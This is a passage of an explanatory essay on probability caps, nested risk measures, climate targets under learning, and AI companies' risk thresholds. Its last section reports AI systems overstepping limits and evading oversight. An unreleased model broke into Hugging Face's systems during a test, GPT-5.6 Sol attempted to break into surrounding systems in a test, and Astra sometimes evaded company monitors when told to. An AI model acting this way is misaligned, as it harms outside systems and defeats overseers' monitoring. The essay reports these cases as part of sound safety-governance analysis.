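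Their only worked example is a machine that an operator can service or leave alone. The risk measure is the expected harm plus a penalty for harm above that expectation. For illustration, suppose a breakdown causes one unit of harm and has a 10% chance of happening with service and 40% without. If the penalty is the average amount by which harm exceeds its mean, the assessed risk is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 with service and 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64 without. A limit below 0.19 is impossible to meet, a limit of at least 0.19 but below 0.64 forces the operator to pay for service, and a limit of 0.64 or more lets the operator save the money.

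The example confirms that the algorithm produces sensible choices, but it has only one uncertain step that affects harm, so it can't show what happens when risk measures compound. The lottery example in Chow and Pavone's companion paper uses plain averages in both the objective and the limit. They left applications such as planetary missions to future work. The case for their method therefore rests on its proofs, and they leave open how costs compare under consistent and inconsistent limits.

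### What the nested figure means

Unlike a limit on ordinary value at risk, a limit on nested value at risk is not equivalent to a cap on the total probability of a large loss. Suppose that a position either loses 100 or loses nothing, and that a bank requires its nested 90% value at risk to be zero. With two stages, the bank must reject a position that has an 11% chance of reaching a state where the chance of loss is 11%, and no chance of loss otherwise, although the total probability of loss is only 1.2%. It may accept a position that has a 10% chance of reaching a state where loss is certain, and a 10% chance of loss otherwise, although the total probability of loss is 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%.

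With n stages, the bank may have to reject positions whose probability of loss is barely above 0.1ⁿ, and it may accept others whose probability is as high as 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For three stages, these values are 0.1% and 27.1%, so one can infer very little about a position's probability of loss from the fact that it passed the nested limit.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) reports conversations with managers who worried that nesting would be too conservative, because it takes extreme quantiles of figures that are already extreme quantiles. The position with a 1.2% chance of loss supports their concern. But the paper also shows that repeating a measure doesn't always raise the assessed risk, as the position with a 19% chance illustrates. It proves that measuring how far a nested measure can deviate from the ordinary one it replaces is NP-hard in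 general.

The number of stages also affects coherent measures. Artzner and colleagues consider a series of fair coin tosses, each winning or losing one unit. A cautious supervisor assumes that the chance of losing any toss could be as high as 60%, whatever happened before. Each toss then has an assessed loss of 0.2, so 100 tosses have an assessed loss of 20. The standard deviation of their total is only 10. The assessed loss grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. An organisation that adopts a nested measure would have to reconsider its limit whenever it adds a review stage.

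### An observation that changes only the assessment

Artzner and colleagues stress that the measured risk of a position depends on the flow of information. An extra observation can therefore change the measured risk of a plan even if the plan ignores it. This gives the planner a reason to avoid the observation, even after nesting has removed conflicts between rankings.

In the release example, suppose the inner measure is the probability of catastrophe given the test result, and the outer measure averages that probability over some share of the worst results. Limiting this nested measure gives the whole-plan cap when the share is 100%, and the per-result cap when the outer measure uses only the single worst result. The two readings of the cap are therefore the ends of a range of nested measures.

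The table covers the plan to release the model fully regardless of the test result. Without the test, the plan's assessed risk is 0.08% in every row.

| Outer measure | Assessed risk with the test | Best plan within 0.1% | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all results | 0.08% | Full release in either case | 0 |
| Average over the worst 50% | 0.16% | Full only if benign | −0.32 |
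| Average over the worst 20% | 0.40% | Full only if benign | −0.32 |
| Worst result | 1% | Full only if benign | −0.32 |

The model, the release and the overall chance of catastrophe are the same in every row. The assessed risk rises because the outer measure gives extra weight to the "dangerous" result, and without a test there is no result to weight. For any share below 80%, the assessed risk exceeds the cap and the free test has negative value. The developer can also predict that its assessed risk will fall on average after the test. Under the 20% measure, the assessed risk is 0.40% before the test and either 0 or 1% afterwards, with an average of 0.08%.

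Under a limit on nested value at risk, free information can have negative value. Suppose a position pays a fee of 20 and carries a 7.5% chance of losing 100. The bank limits its nested 90% value at risk, before the fee, to 50. With no information in between, the value at risk is zero, so the bank takes the position and expects a profit of 12.5. Now suppose a free report will reveal whether the market is calm, with no chance of the loss, or stressed, with a 15% chance. The value at risk is then zero in a calm market and 100 in a stressed one. The two markets are equally likely, so the nested value at risk of holding the position in both is 100, which exceeds the limit. The bank can hold the position only in a calm market, which reduces its expected profit to 10, so the report is worth −2.5.

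With a perfect forecast, however, the bank would avoid the position whenever the loss was coming and otherwise collect the fee. Its expected profit would be 18.5, so the EVPI is 6. Only the imperfect report does harm here, unlike in Blau's example, where perfect information was worse than sample information.

Economists call people indifferent to the temporal resolution of risk if they do not mind when a risk resolves, as long as the timing changes nothing else. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) examine this property for consumers who decide how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Standard models cannot combine this indifference with both time consistency and risk attitudes that can be set separately from time attitudes. Discounted expected utility keeps the indifference and the consistency but ties the two attitudes together. The nested measures in the last three rows of the table give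 up the indifference.

A similar conflict limits the search for a better risk measure. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* shows that nesting coherent measures which depend only on the distribution of outcomes gives another such measure only in the case of the expectation or the worst case. Without the requirement of coherence, one more family is available. Bielecki and colleagues report a 2009 proof by Kupper and Schachermayer that the only relevant time-consistent measure of this kind is the entropic risk measure:

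(1/γ) · ln E[ exp(γL) ]

where γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. This is the sure loss that someone with an exponential utility function would find exactly as bad as the gamble.

For a catastrophe of fixed size c and probability p, the formula becomes (1/γ) · ln(1 + p(exp(γc) − 1)). This value rises with p and depends on no other feature of the plan, so limiting it is equivalent to a whole-plan cap on p. Limiting the expected loss is also equivalent to such a cap, while a worst-case limit below c forbids any plan with a chance of catastrophe. A developer that wants a rule between a whole-plan cap and a complete ban must therefore give up time consistency or let the assessed risk depend on what it will learn along the way.

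## Climate targets when knowledge will improve, 2009 to the present

Governments have agreed to try to keep global warming below 2°C. Nobody can guarantee that outcome, so economists who work out the cheapest way to achieve it require the target to be met with a certain probability, usually 66%, which makes it a chance constraint. Over the decades this will take, scientists will learn more about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Some climate economists concluded around 2010 that a fixed cap doesn't work well when such learning is expected, and proposed replacing it with a price.

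### From a temperature limit to a chance constraint

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change argued for the 2°C limit as a precaution that would keep the planet fairly close to conditions known from the past 800,000 years. A UN conference in Cancún adopted the limit in 2010, and the Paris Agreement reaffirmed it in 2015. Economists who accept the limit look for the cheapest way to meet it. This approach, called cost-effectiveness analysis, doesn't require them to put a monetary value on lost lives and species.

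The main obstacle to a guarantee is uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a 90% probability that it is below 6°C, but nobody can rule out higher values. In 2011 UN negotiators spoke of a "likely" chance of meeting the limit, which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%.

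Held and Schreyer trace the first cost-effectiveness studies of such targets to den Elzen and van Vuuren in 2007 and to Held and three co-authors in 2009. The 2009 study used chance-constrained programming. For the 66% target, the problem is:

minimise the cost of cutting emissions
subject to P(peak warming > 2°C) ≤ 34%

Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, recalls that the 2009 study also found that a model using one well-chosen value of climate sensitivity instead of probabilities gave almost the same investments as the full calculation, with timing that differed by at most a decade. This helps justify reading the roughly 1,000 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report as plans for a probabilistic target, although most came from models without explicit probabilities.

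These calculations assumed that knowledge would not improve. But a 2008 estimate, which Held and Schreyer cite, suggested that observations would reduce the uncertainty about climate sensitivity by 20–40% within one to four decades. Planners will therefore make some decisions before they learn more and others afterwards, and carbon dioxide emitted early will still be in the atmosphere when they make the later ones.

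### Three possible climates and a 50% cap

Matthias Schmidt, Lorenz and two co-authors showed what can go wrong in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* (2011). In their example, climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 4°C with equal probability, and the chance of crossing the 2°C limit must not exceed 50%. The planner can choose from three policies. The costs in the table are illustrative.

| Policy | Climate sensitivities at which it meets the limit | Chance of crossing the limit, without learning | Cost |
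|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2°C | 2/3 | 1 |
| II | 2°C and 3°C | 1/3 | 2 |
| III | 2°C, 3°C and 4°C | 0 | 6 |

Without learning, the planner chooses policy II, the cheapest one within the cap, and pays 2. Now suppose that the planner learns the true sensitivity before acting and applies the cap to the updated probabilities. The planner then needs policy I, II or III, depending on the result, and the expected cost is (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3. The value of information is therefore 2 − 3 = −1. In general,

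value = C(II) − [ C(I) + C(II) + C(III) ] / 3 = [ 2C(II) − C(I) − C(III) ] / 3

This is negative whenever the cheapest and dearest policies together cost more than twice the middle one. That is plausible, because each further cut in emissions tends to cost more than the one before. (The formula printed in the article has the opposite sign, but its authors clearly mean that learning raises the cost.)

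This is Blau's result in a new setting, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that it holds with partial learning as well as perfect information. Perfect information makes the cap stricter, because once the planner knows the sensitivity, a policy's chance of crossing the limit is either zero or 100%, and a 50% cap allows only zero. In the partial-learning case, sensitivity has a continuous distribution with a median of about 3°C, and a 50% cap requires a policy that stays within the limit for every value up to the median. New information lowers the median to about 2°C, leaves it unchanged or raises it to about 4°C. The planner again chooses policy I, II or III, so the value of information is the same as before.

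In this case, partial learning raises the planner's expected cost without making the climate safer. The chance of crossing the limit is 50% without learning and 50% after each possible piece of news.

Bad news can also leave the planner with no permitted policy. Suppose no policy can meet the limit if sensitivity is 4°C, so policy III doesn't exist. Policy II still satisfies the cap as long as the planner doesn't know the sensitivity. But if the planner learns that it is 4°C, every policy breaks the cap, and the method can't be used to choose among them. Under perfect information, this can happen with any limit that can't be met for certain, whatever probability the target allows. Raising the limit to 3 or 4°C might restore a permitted policy, but the analysis would no longer be about the 2°C target, and information could still have negative value.

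A whole-plan cap avoids both problems. The planner could choose policy I after learning that sensitivity is 2°C, policy II after 3°C, and no policy after 4°C. The overall chance of crossing the limit would be one third, within the cap, and the expected cost would be 1. Learning would save money, but only because the planner adopts no policy when the climate is most sensitive.

### Three ways to apply the cap

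Held and Schreyer looked for a version of the cap that would still work with learning. They first decided that a planner who cannot meet the cap should minimize the chance of crossing the limit, and consider cost only after that. They then compared three criteria.

The problem with a per-result cap is that it can force extreme emissions cuts before the result is known. Climate sensitivity has no known upper bound, so some possible result could make the cap impossible to meet. The planner can reduce the risk in that case by cutting emissions earlier, and will pay any amount to do so, however unlikely the result is, because reducing the risk takes priority over cost. Policy for the next few decades could therefore depend on whether a modeller included one very pessimistic scenario.

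Under a whole-plan cap, the planner may return to business as usual after the worst news, as in the example above. Held and Schreyer reject this kind of cap because it violates consequentialism.

One proposed alternative is a recursive criterion, which describes how a sophisticated planner behaves. After the news, the planner applies the cap to the updated probabilities. Before the news, the planner predicts those later choices and applies the cap to the average risk they produce.

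Suppose there is an 80% chance of good news and a 20% chance of bad news, and the lowest achievable risk after bad news is 60%. After good news, a planner who wants to save money will relax until the risk reaches the permitted 34%. The average risk is then 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 60% = 39.2%, over the cap. The planner must therefore cut emissions as far as possible before the news, unless good news would leave some of the permitted risk unused. If the risk after good news were 20% with no further effort, the average would be 28%, and the planner could take cost into account.

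| Where the cap applies | Effort before the news | Response to the worst news |
|---|---|---|
| To each result | Maximum, if any result could put the cap out of reach | Lowest achievable risk |
| To the average over all results | Moderate, if the cap is within reach | Possibly no further effort |
| To the average at first, then to the actual result | Maximum, unless good news leaves enough permitted risk unused | Lowest achievable risk |

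Held and Schreyer prefer the recursive criterion. They expect it to give moderate advice if the good news is very good or comes so late that the world has largely stopped using fossil fuels. They did not test how often this would happen in a realistic model.

### A price for crossing the limit

Schmidt and colleagues proposed cost-risk analysis, which replaces the cap with a price. The planner chooses the policy that minimises

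E[ C + β · X ]

where C is the cost of cutting emissions, X measures how badly the policy misses the limit, and β is the price of one unit of X. The calibration, which later work added, links the price to the official target. The planner assumes at first that nothing will be learned, tries different values of β, and picks the one at which the best policy has exactly a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. That price then stays fixed when the planner considers learning.

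Information can't have negative value under this rule. The planner minimises an expected total and no policy is off limits, so Good's proof applies. A best policy also always exists, even when the limit can't be met. According to Held, an anonymous reviewer went further and argued that it makes no sense to ask for the value of information under a cap, because the objective leaves out the benefits of meeting the target. On this view, the −1 in the example is only a change in cost.

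In the first version, X was 1 if warming crossed the limit and 0 if it didn't, so β was a price on the probability of crossing. If β is 5 in the example with three policies, policy II is best without learning, with a total of 2 + 5/3, or about 3.67. Perfect information lowers the expected total to about 2.67, so it is worth 1. But if sensitivity turns out to be 4°C, meeting the limit costs 6 and crossing it costs only 5. The penalty is the same whether warming reaches 2.1°C or 5°C, so the planner makes no effort at all, which is also the result under the whole-plan cap.

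Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, found the same abrupt return to business as usual in a full economic model. They replaced the probability of crossing with a measure of how far and for how long warming exceeds the limit:

X = Σ over t of max(0, T(t) − 2) · exp(−δt)

Here T(t) is the warming in year t, in degrees, and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Apart from discounting, two years at 2.5°C add the same penalty as one year at 3°C. Every further tenth of a degree now adds to the penalty, so a planner who has missed the limit still has a reason to reduce warming.

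Neubersch and colleagues justified the change with the Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. Under this axiom, if the world has already emitted more than the best plan allowed, the new best plan should exceed the old total by no more than necessary. Held later proved, for a simplified model in which only total emissions matter, that the axiom holds for every plausible pattern of costs only if the penalty is convex, meaning that each extra tonne adds at least as much to it as the tonne before. The mildest penalty that meets this condition rises in a straight line above 2°C.

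The argument depends on treating 2°C as a precaution. If the limit existed only because scientists knew that crossing 2°C would destroy a particular ice sheet, there would be less reason to keep cutting emissions once the ice sheet was lost.

### What perfect information would be worth

Neubersch and colleagues used MIND, a model of the world economy that calculates how much to invest in fossil and renewable energy and how much warming results. They gave 20 values of climate sensitivity equal probability. Investors knew in advance the date, between 2015 and 2075, when they would learn the true value, and they could adjust their plans from then on.

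Without learning, the price and the cap led to similar investments until 2050. Held explains this with a simplified model, in which both methods give the same plan if the decisions that matter come in the first half of the century, the warming that matters comes later, and warming depends only on total emissions. After 2050 the plans in MIND diverged. Under the cap, the planner resumed investing in fossil fuels to stop temperatures from falling, because cooling below the target brought no benefit. Under the price, lower temperatures still reduced the penalty in the climates above the limit. The cost of cutting emissions was equivalent to a permanent loss of 1.3% of consumption under the cap and 1.5% under the price. Including the penalty for warming above 2°C, the total loss under the price was about 3.3%.

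Neubersch, Roth and Held (2015) estimate in *Temperature targets revisited under climate sensitivity uncertainty* that learning the true climate response in 2015 instead of 2075 is worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, depending on the discount rate and the attitude to risk. The upper end amounts to hundreds of billions of euros a year, about a third of the cost of cutting emissions. The value halves if the information comes 5 to 15 years later. These figures are upper bounds on what real research could be worth in the model.

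Under a strict target, most of the value of information came from cheaper policies if the climate turned out to be less sensitive. Emissions were high anyway under a loose target, and the information mainly helped the planner reduce warming above the limit.

Without learning, requiring a 66% chance of staying below 2.5°C led to the same plan as requiring a 42% chance of staying below 2°C. With perfect information, the plans differed because the planner then aimed for the temperature limit itself, and 2.5°C is cheaper to meet than 2°C.

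### Does a price abandon the target?

Some supporters of the target object that weighing the risk of exceeding it against savings defeats its purpose. The German Advisory Council wrote in 2011 of damage so intolerable that "even large-scale benefits in other areas could not compensate" for it. Under cost-risk analysis, a large enough saving always justifies exceeding the target.

Held and Schreyer argue that a supporter who wants to avoid crossing 2°C at any cost would have to demand the greatest possible effort at all times, because no effort reduces the risk to zero. A supporter who accepts a 34% chance of crossing has already weighed risk against cost, since a smaller chance would be more expensive. The council itself had said in 1995 that the 2°C target was reasonable only because it wouldn't be excessively expensive. The 66% figure came from negotiations, and Held and Schreyer see no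 scientific reason why a rise in risk from 34% to 35% should be worse than any other one-point rise.

Schmidt and colleagues add that governments never meant the target to be fixed. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 provided for strengthening it in light of new science. Revising a target requires weighing costs against risks, and a price makes that trade-off explicit.

These are good replies to someone who accepts a probabilistic target. However, Held and Schreyer describe a supporter of such a target who cares little about small risks but would spend everything once crossing the limit becomes almost certain. A constant price per unit of risk can't represent this attitude, which violates the independence axiom. The supporter has to choose between that attitude and a guarantee that information will never be unwelcome.

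### Later tests of the price

A price can be used to evaluate plans that a cap rules out. Roth, Neubersch and Held (2020), in *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis*, used MIND to study what happens if the world starts cutting emissions too late to meet the 2°C target. They kept the price at the level that matched the target when cuts start in 2010.

| Start of climate policy | Cost of cutting emissions | Penalty for exceeding 2°C | Total loss |
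|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.49% | 2.06% | 3.55% |
| 2050 | 0.36% | 6.89% | 7.25% |

The total loss doubles, but the cost of cutting emissions falls by three quarters, because emissions are cut by much less. A government that looked only at this cost would see a reason to delay. For any start after 2020, the best policy was to cut emissions by 13.3% a year, the fastest rate the model allowed. Roth and colleagues left out technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which could change this result.

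Held found that the calibration can fail when the distribution of climate sensitivity has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values declines only slowly. With one well-known such distribution, the expected harm from one more tonne of emissions is infinite at any fixed price, so the calibration can match the 66% target only by pushing the price towards zero. If later evidence ruled out the extreme values, the harm would become finite while the price stayed near zero, and the planner would stop cutting emissions. Held suggests ignoring warming above some maximum temperature, since a cautious planner would hardly care whether the Earth became as hot as Venus or one degree hotter.

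The value of information also depends on whether the price is constant or varies over time, which the target doesn't determine. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (Khabbazan, 2022) tested cost-risk analysis in PRICE, a version of the widely used DICE model with 20 possible climate sensitivities. This model couldn't achieve a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, so the test used 50%. With a constant price, information that arrived between 2020 and 2060 was worth 1.2–1.6% of baseline welfare. It was worth at most 0.07% when the price varied over time so that the plan without learning matched the capped plan throughout, which avoided the extra cost that a constant price adds.

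Both sets of prices met the same target when nobody expected to learn anything, but the values they gave differed more than tenfold. The emergency prices in the flood pump example had the same effect. The estimate that perfect information could be worth a third of the cost of cutting emissions therefore depends on the choice of a constant price as well as on the 2°C target.

### Damage estimates and planning in advance

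One way to make the price less arbitrary is to use it only for harm that nobody can estimate. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested counting market damage directly and keeping the target-based penalty for everything else. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes how Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz tested a similar approach. They estimated damage to farming, health and worker productivity, and found that it explained 58% of the risk implied by a 65% chance of staying below 2°C, so the penalty has to cover the rest. They also found that the cap and the price gave nearly the same results after they updated MIND's climate model, which supports Held's explanation.

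Other researchers have kept the probability cap but left out learning. In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) combined DICE with a climate model that has 600 equally likely versions, each consistent with observations and with larger models. They looked for a single plan that would meet a target in a chosen share of the 600 versions. For comparison, they worked out the best plan for each version, as if that version were known from the start to be correct.

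For a 50% chance of staying below 2°C, the single plan reached net-zero emissions three years earlier than the median of the separate plans, and its carbon price in 2030 was 8% higher. For a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, it reached net zero 35 years earlier and the carbon price was 64% higher. No plan gave a 95% chance of staying below 1.5°C. Under the single plans, carbon dioxide removal also continued long after net zero, in case the climate warms slowly and temperatures peak late.

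These comparisons don't show whether information would have a negative value under the cap, because that depends on the average cost of the separate plans, which a few very expensive ones can raise far above the median. If the target is impossible to meet in some version of the climate, that version has no separate plan to include in the average.

Gasser and colleagues give several reasons for leaving learning out. The range for climate sensitivity has narrowed little over six IPCC reports, and if the world warms only slightly, the signal may stay too weak to narrow it much further. A modeller would also have to make arbitrary assumptions about what people will learn and when, and sometimes about penalties like the one in cost-risk analysis. And learning would have to be very fast to affect the carbon price in 2030 or the date of net zero.

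These are sound reasons to act without waiting for better knowledge. They are less helpful for the second half of the century, when, as Gasser and colleagues accept, learning would make a difference. Gasser and colleagues present their results as plans that governments can revise when new information arrives. But a government that revises its plan by applying the same cap to the new probabilities is acting as a myopic planner. It may have to abandon its old plan, or find that no plan satisfies the cap.

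## AI risk thresholds and how evaluations change decisions, 2023 to 2026

Governments attach a probability to the 2°C target, but none of the main rules for advanced AI sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The 0.1% cap in the release example therefore has no real-world counterpart yet. AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things. A capability threshold is also a pass-or-fail test on current evidence, so some of the results about probability caps also apply to it.

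### Proposals for a numerical cap

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early case for stating directly how much risk is too much. One of their examples caps how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to choose a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They thought regulators should eventually set the risk limits.

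*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that developers set a numerical risk tolerance and translate it into measurable targets for capabilities and safeguards. Aviation has long used this approach, and US guidance accepts a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. But engineers can draw on long records of how parts fail, while AI developers have no such record for catastrophes.

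The release example shows how a company could derive a capability threshold from a cap. Full release of a dangerous model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, so a 0.1% cap allows full release only if the chance that the model is dangerous is at most 10%. The resulting rule refers only to what the model can do. To apply it, though, the developer must know how sure it has to be that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and the companies' frameworks don't give that number.

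### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in words. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The policy recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This resembles a limit on the increase in a probability, but the policy gives no number. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic broadly expects to meet it in this case but does not guarantee that it will.

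The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. This is closer to weighing risks against benefits than to capping risk, but Anthropic grades risk in words and doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given level of it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop at either "very low" or "low" risk.

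OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks several kinds of dangerous capability and defines two levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened this requirement. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

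The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels and tests for early signs of them. The company sets an alert threshold for each test, with a margin for progress between rounds of testing, so that it should get a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

### What codes and laws add

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable with a safety margin. The code therefore allows a company to adopt a probability cap, but doesn't require one or supply a number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to show how the company meets the code and California's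 law, has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by its size but sets no limit on its probability. The law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use and follow their own frameworks, so a company that wrote a numerical cap into its framework would be legally bound by it. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law also require published frameworks from January 2027, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028.

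| Rule | What triggers a decision | Current evidence or expectations | Does it reset with each model? | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A capability or use described in words, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Current evidence, except that a doubled pace may be observed or expected | Yes for capabilities, no for the pace | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports |
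| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability | Current evidence, including failure to rule out a level | Yes | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | An early-warning result | Current evidence, with a margin for expected progress | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| EU code | A risk tier that the developer defines | Current evidence, with a safety margin | Yes, with updates as the model changes | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
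| State laws | The developer's own published thresholds | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | California requires a report for each new model | The developer |

Rules that apply to each model separately don't limit the total risk. A company that released 20 models, each with an independent 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe, would stay under a 0.1% cap every time but run a total risk of about 1.6%. Capability thresholds don't limit the total either, since any number of models can fall just short of them.

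### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what a company may do when a model crosses its highest threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

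OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

The work also slowed because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused some training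 for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing power.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it had found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

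OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The test results show that the safeguards improved but don't give the probability of severe harm. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to know how many attackers will try, how often one will get past every layer of defence, and how much damage a successful attack would do. It would also have to account for its disclosure in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. A probability cap would have forced OpenAI to combine all this into one number, while the "sufficiently minimize"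 standard allowed it to make a judgement without one.

OpenAI's framework already called for stronger safeguards if a model became this capable, so the company was following its existing plan when it responded to new evidence with the August pause. The developer in the release example, by contrast, abandoned its plan when it got the result.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. But OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on 1 September as on 7 August, so the release didn't depend on a looser definition.

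### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has a longer history, in which new evidence is harder to separate from new definitions. The company added the threshold in October 2024. In 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold, so uncertainty about that distance counted against release.

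By February 2026 Anthropic was finding this standard difficult to apply. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for all its more capable models. It thus took a precaution similar to the one required above the threshold, without having to decide exactly when a model crossed it.

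Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy. The new research threshold applied if AI compressed two years of progress into one. In April the company specified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it changed the threshold again, so that it would not be met if AI assistance doubled the pace of progress but a shortage of computing power had halved it, leaving the overall pace as before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

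The nonprofit evaluator METR found in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had sections on the revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the AI research threshold.

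Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation, the private version of the August report implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. A small change in the estimate or the definition could have changed the verdict with hardly any change in the danger, and the same is true of a probability cap.

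The same evidence can also trigger one version of the rule and not another because their standards of proof differ, even when both describe a similar capability. If Anthropic had needed to show that it was well short of the threshold, METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would have been a serious obstacle. Under the 2026 policy, however, the threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that it has been reached.

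On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's evidence already showed that the threshold had been crossed.

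A threshold based on expectations has an advantage because by the time a test shows that progress has accelerated, the research behind it has already happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

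The policy also leaves open what it means to "expect" a doubling. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the pace will quadruple and a 60% chance that it will stay the same. The average is 2.2 times the old pace, but the pace will probably not double. A company that uses the average would declare the threshold met, while a company that requires a better than even chance of a doubling would not.

Anthropic's November statement followed from what it had learned and forecast, whereas in February, April and July it changed the rule itself. Those changes may have affected the timing of the statement, since the July version took effect a week before the date that the August report assessed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects AI companies to modify a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. He also expects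 them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. Anthropic's record offers some support for the first expectation but doesn't prove it, and the company did eventually declare that it had met the revised threshold.

### Thresholds that lose their consequences

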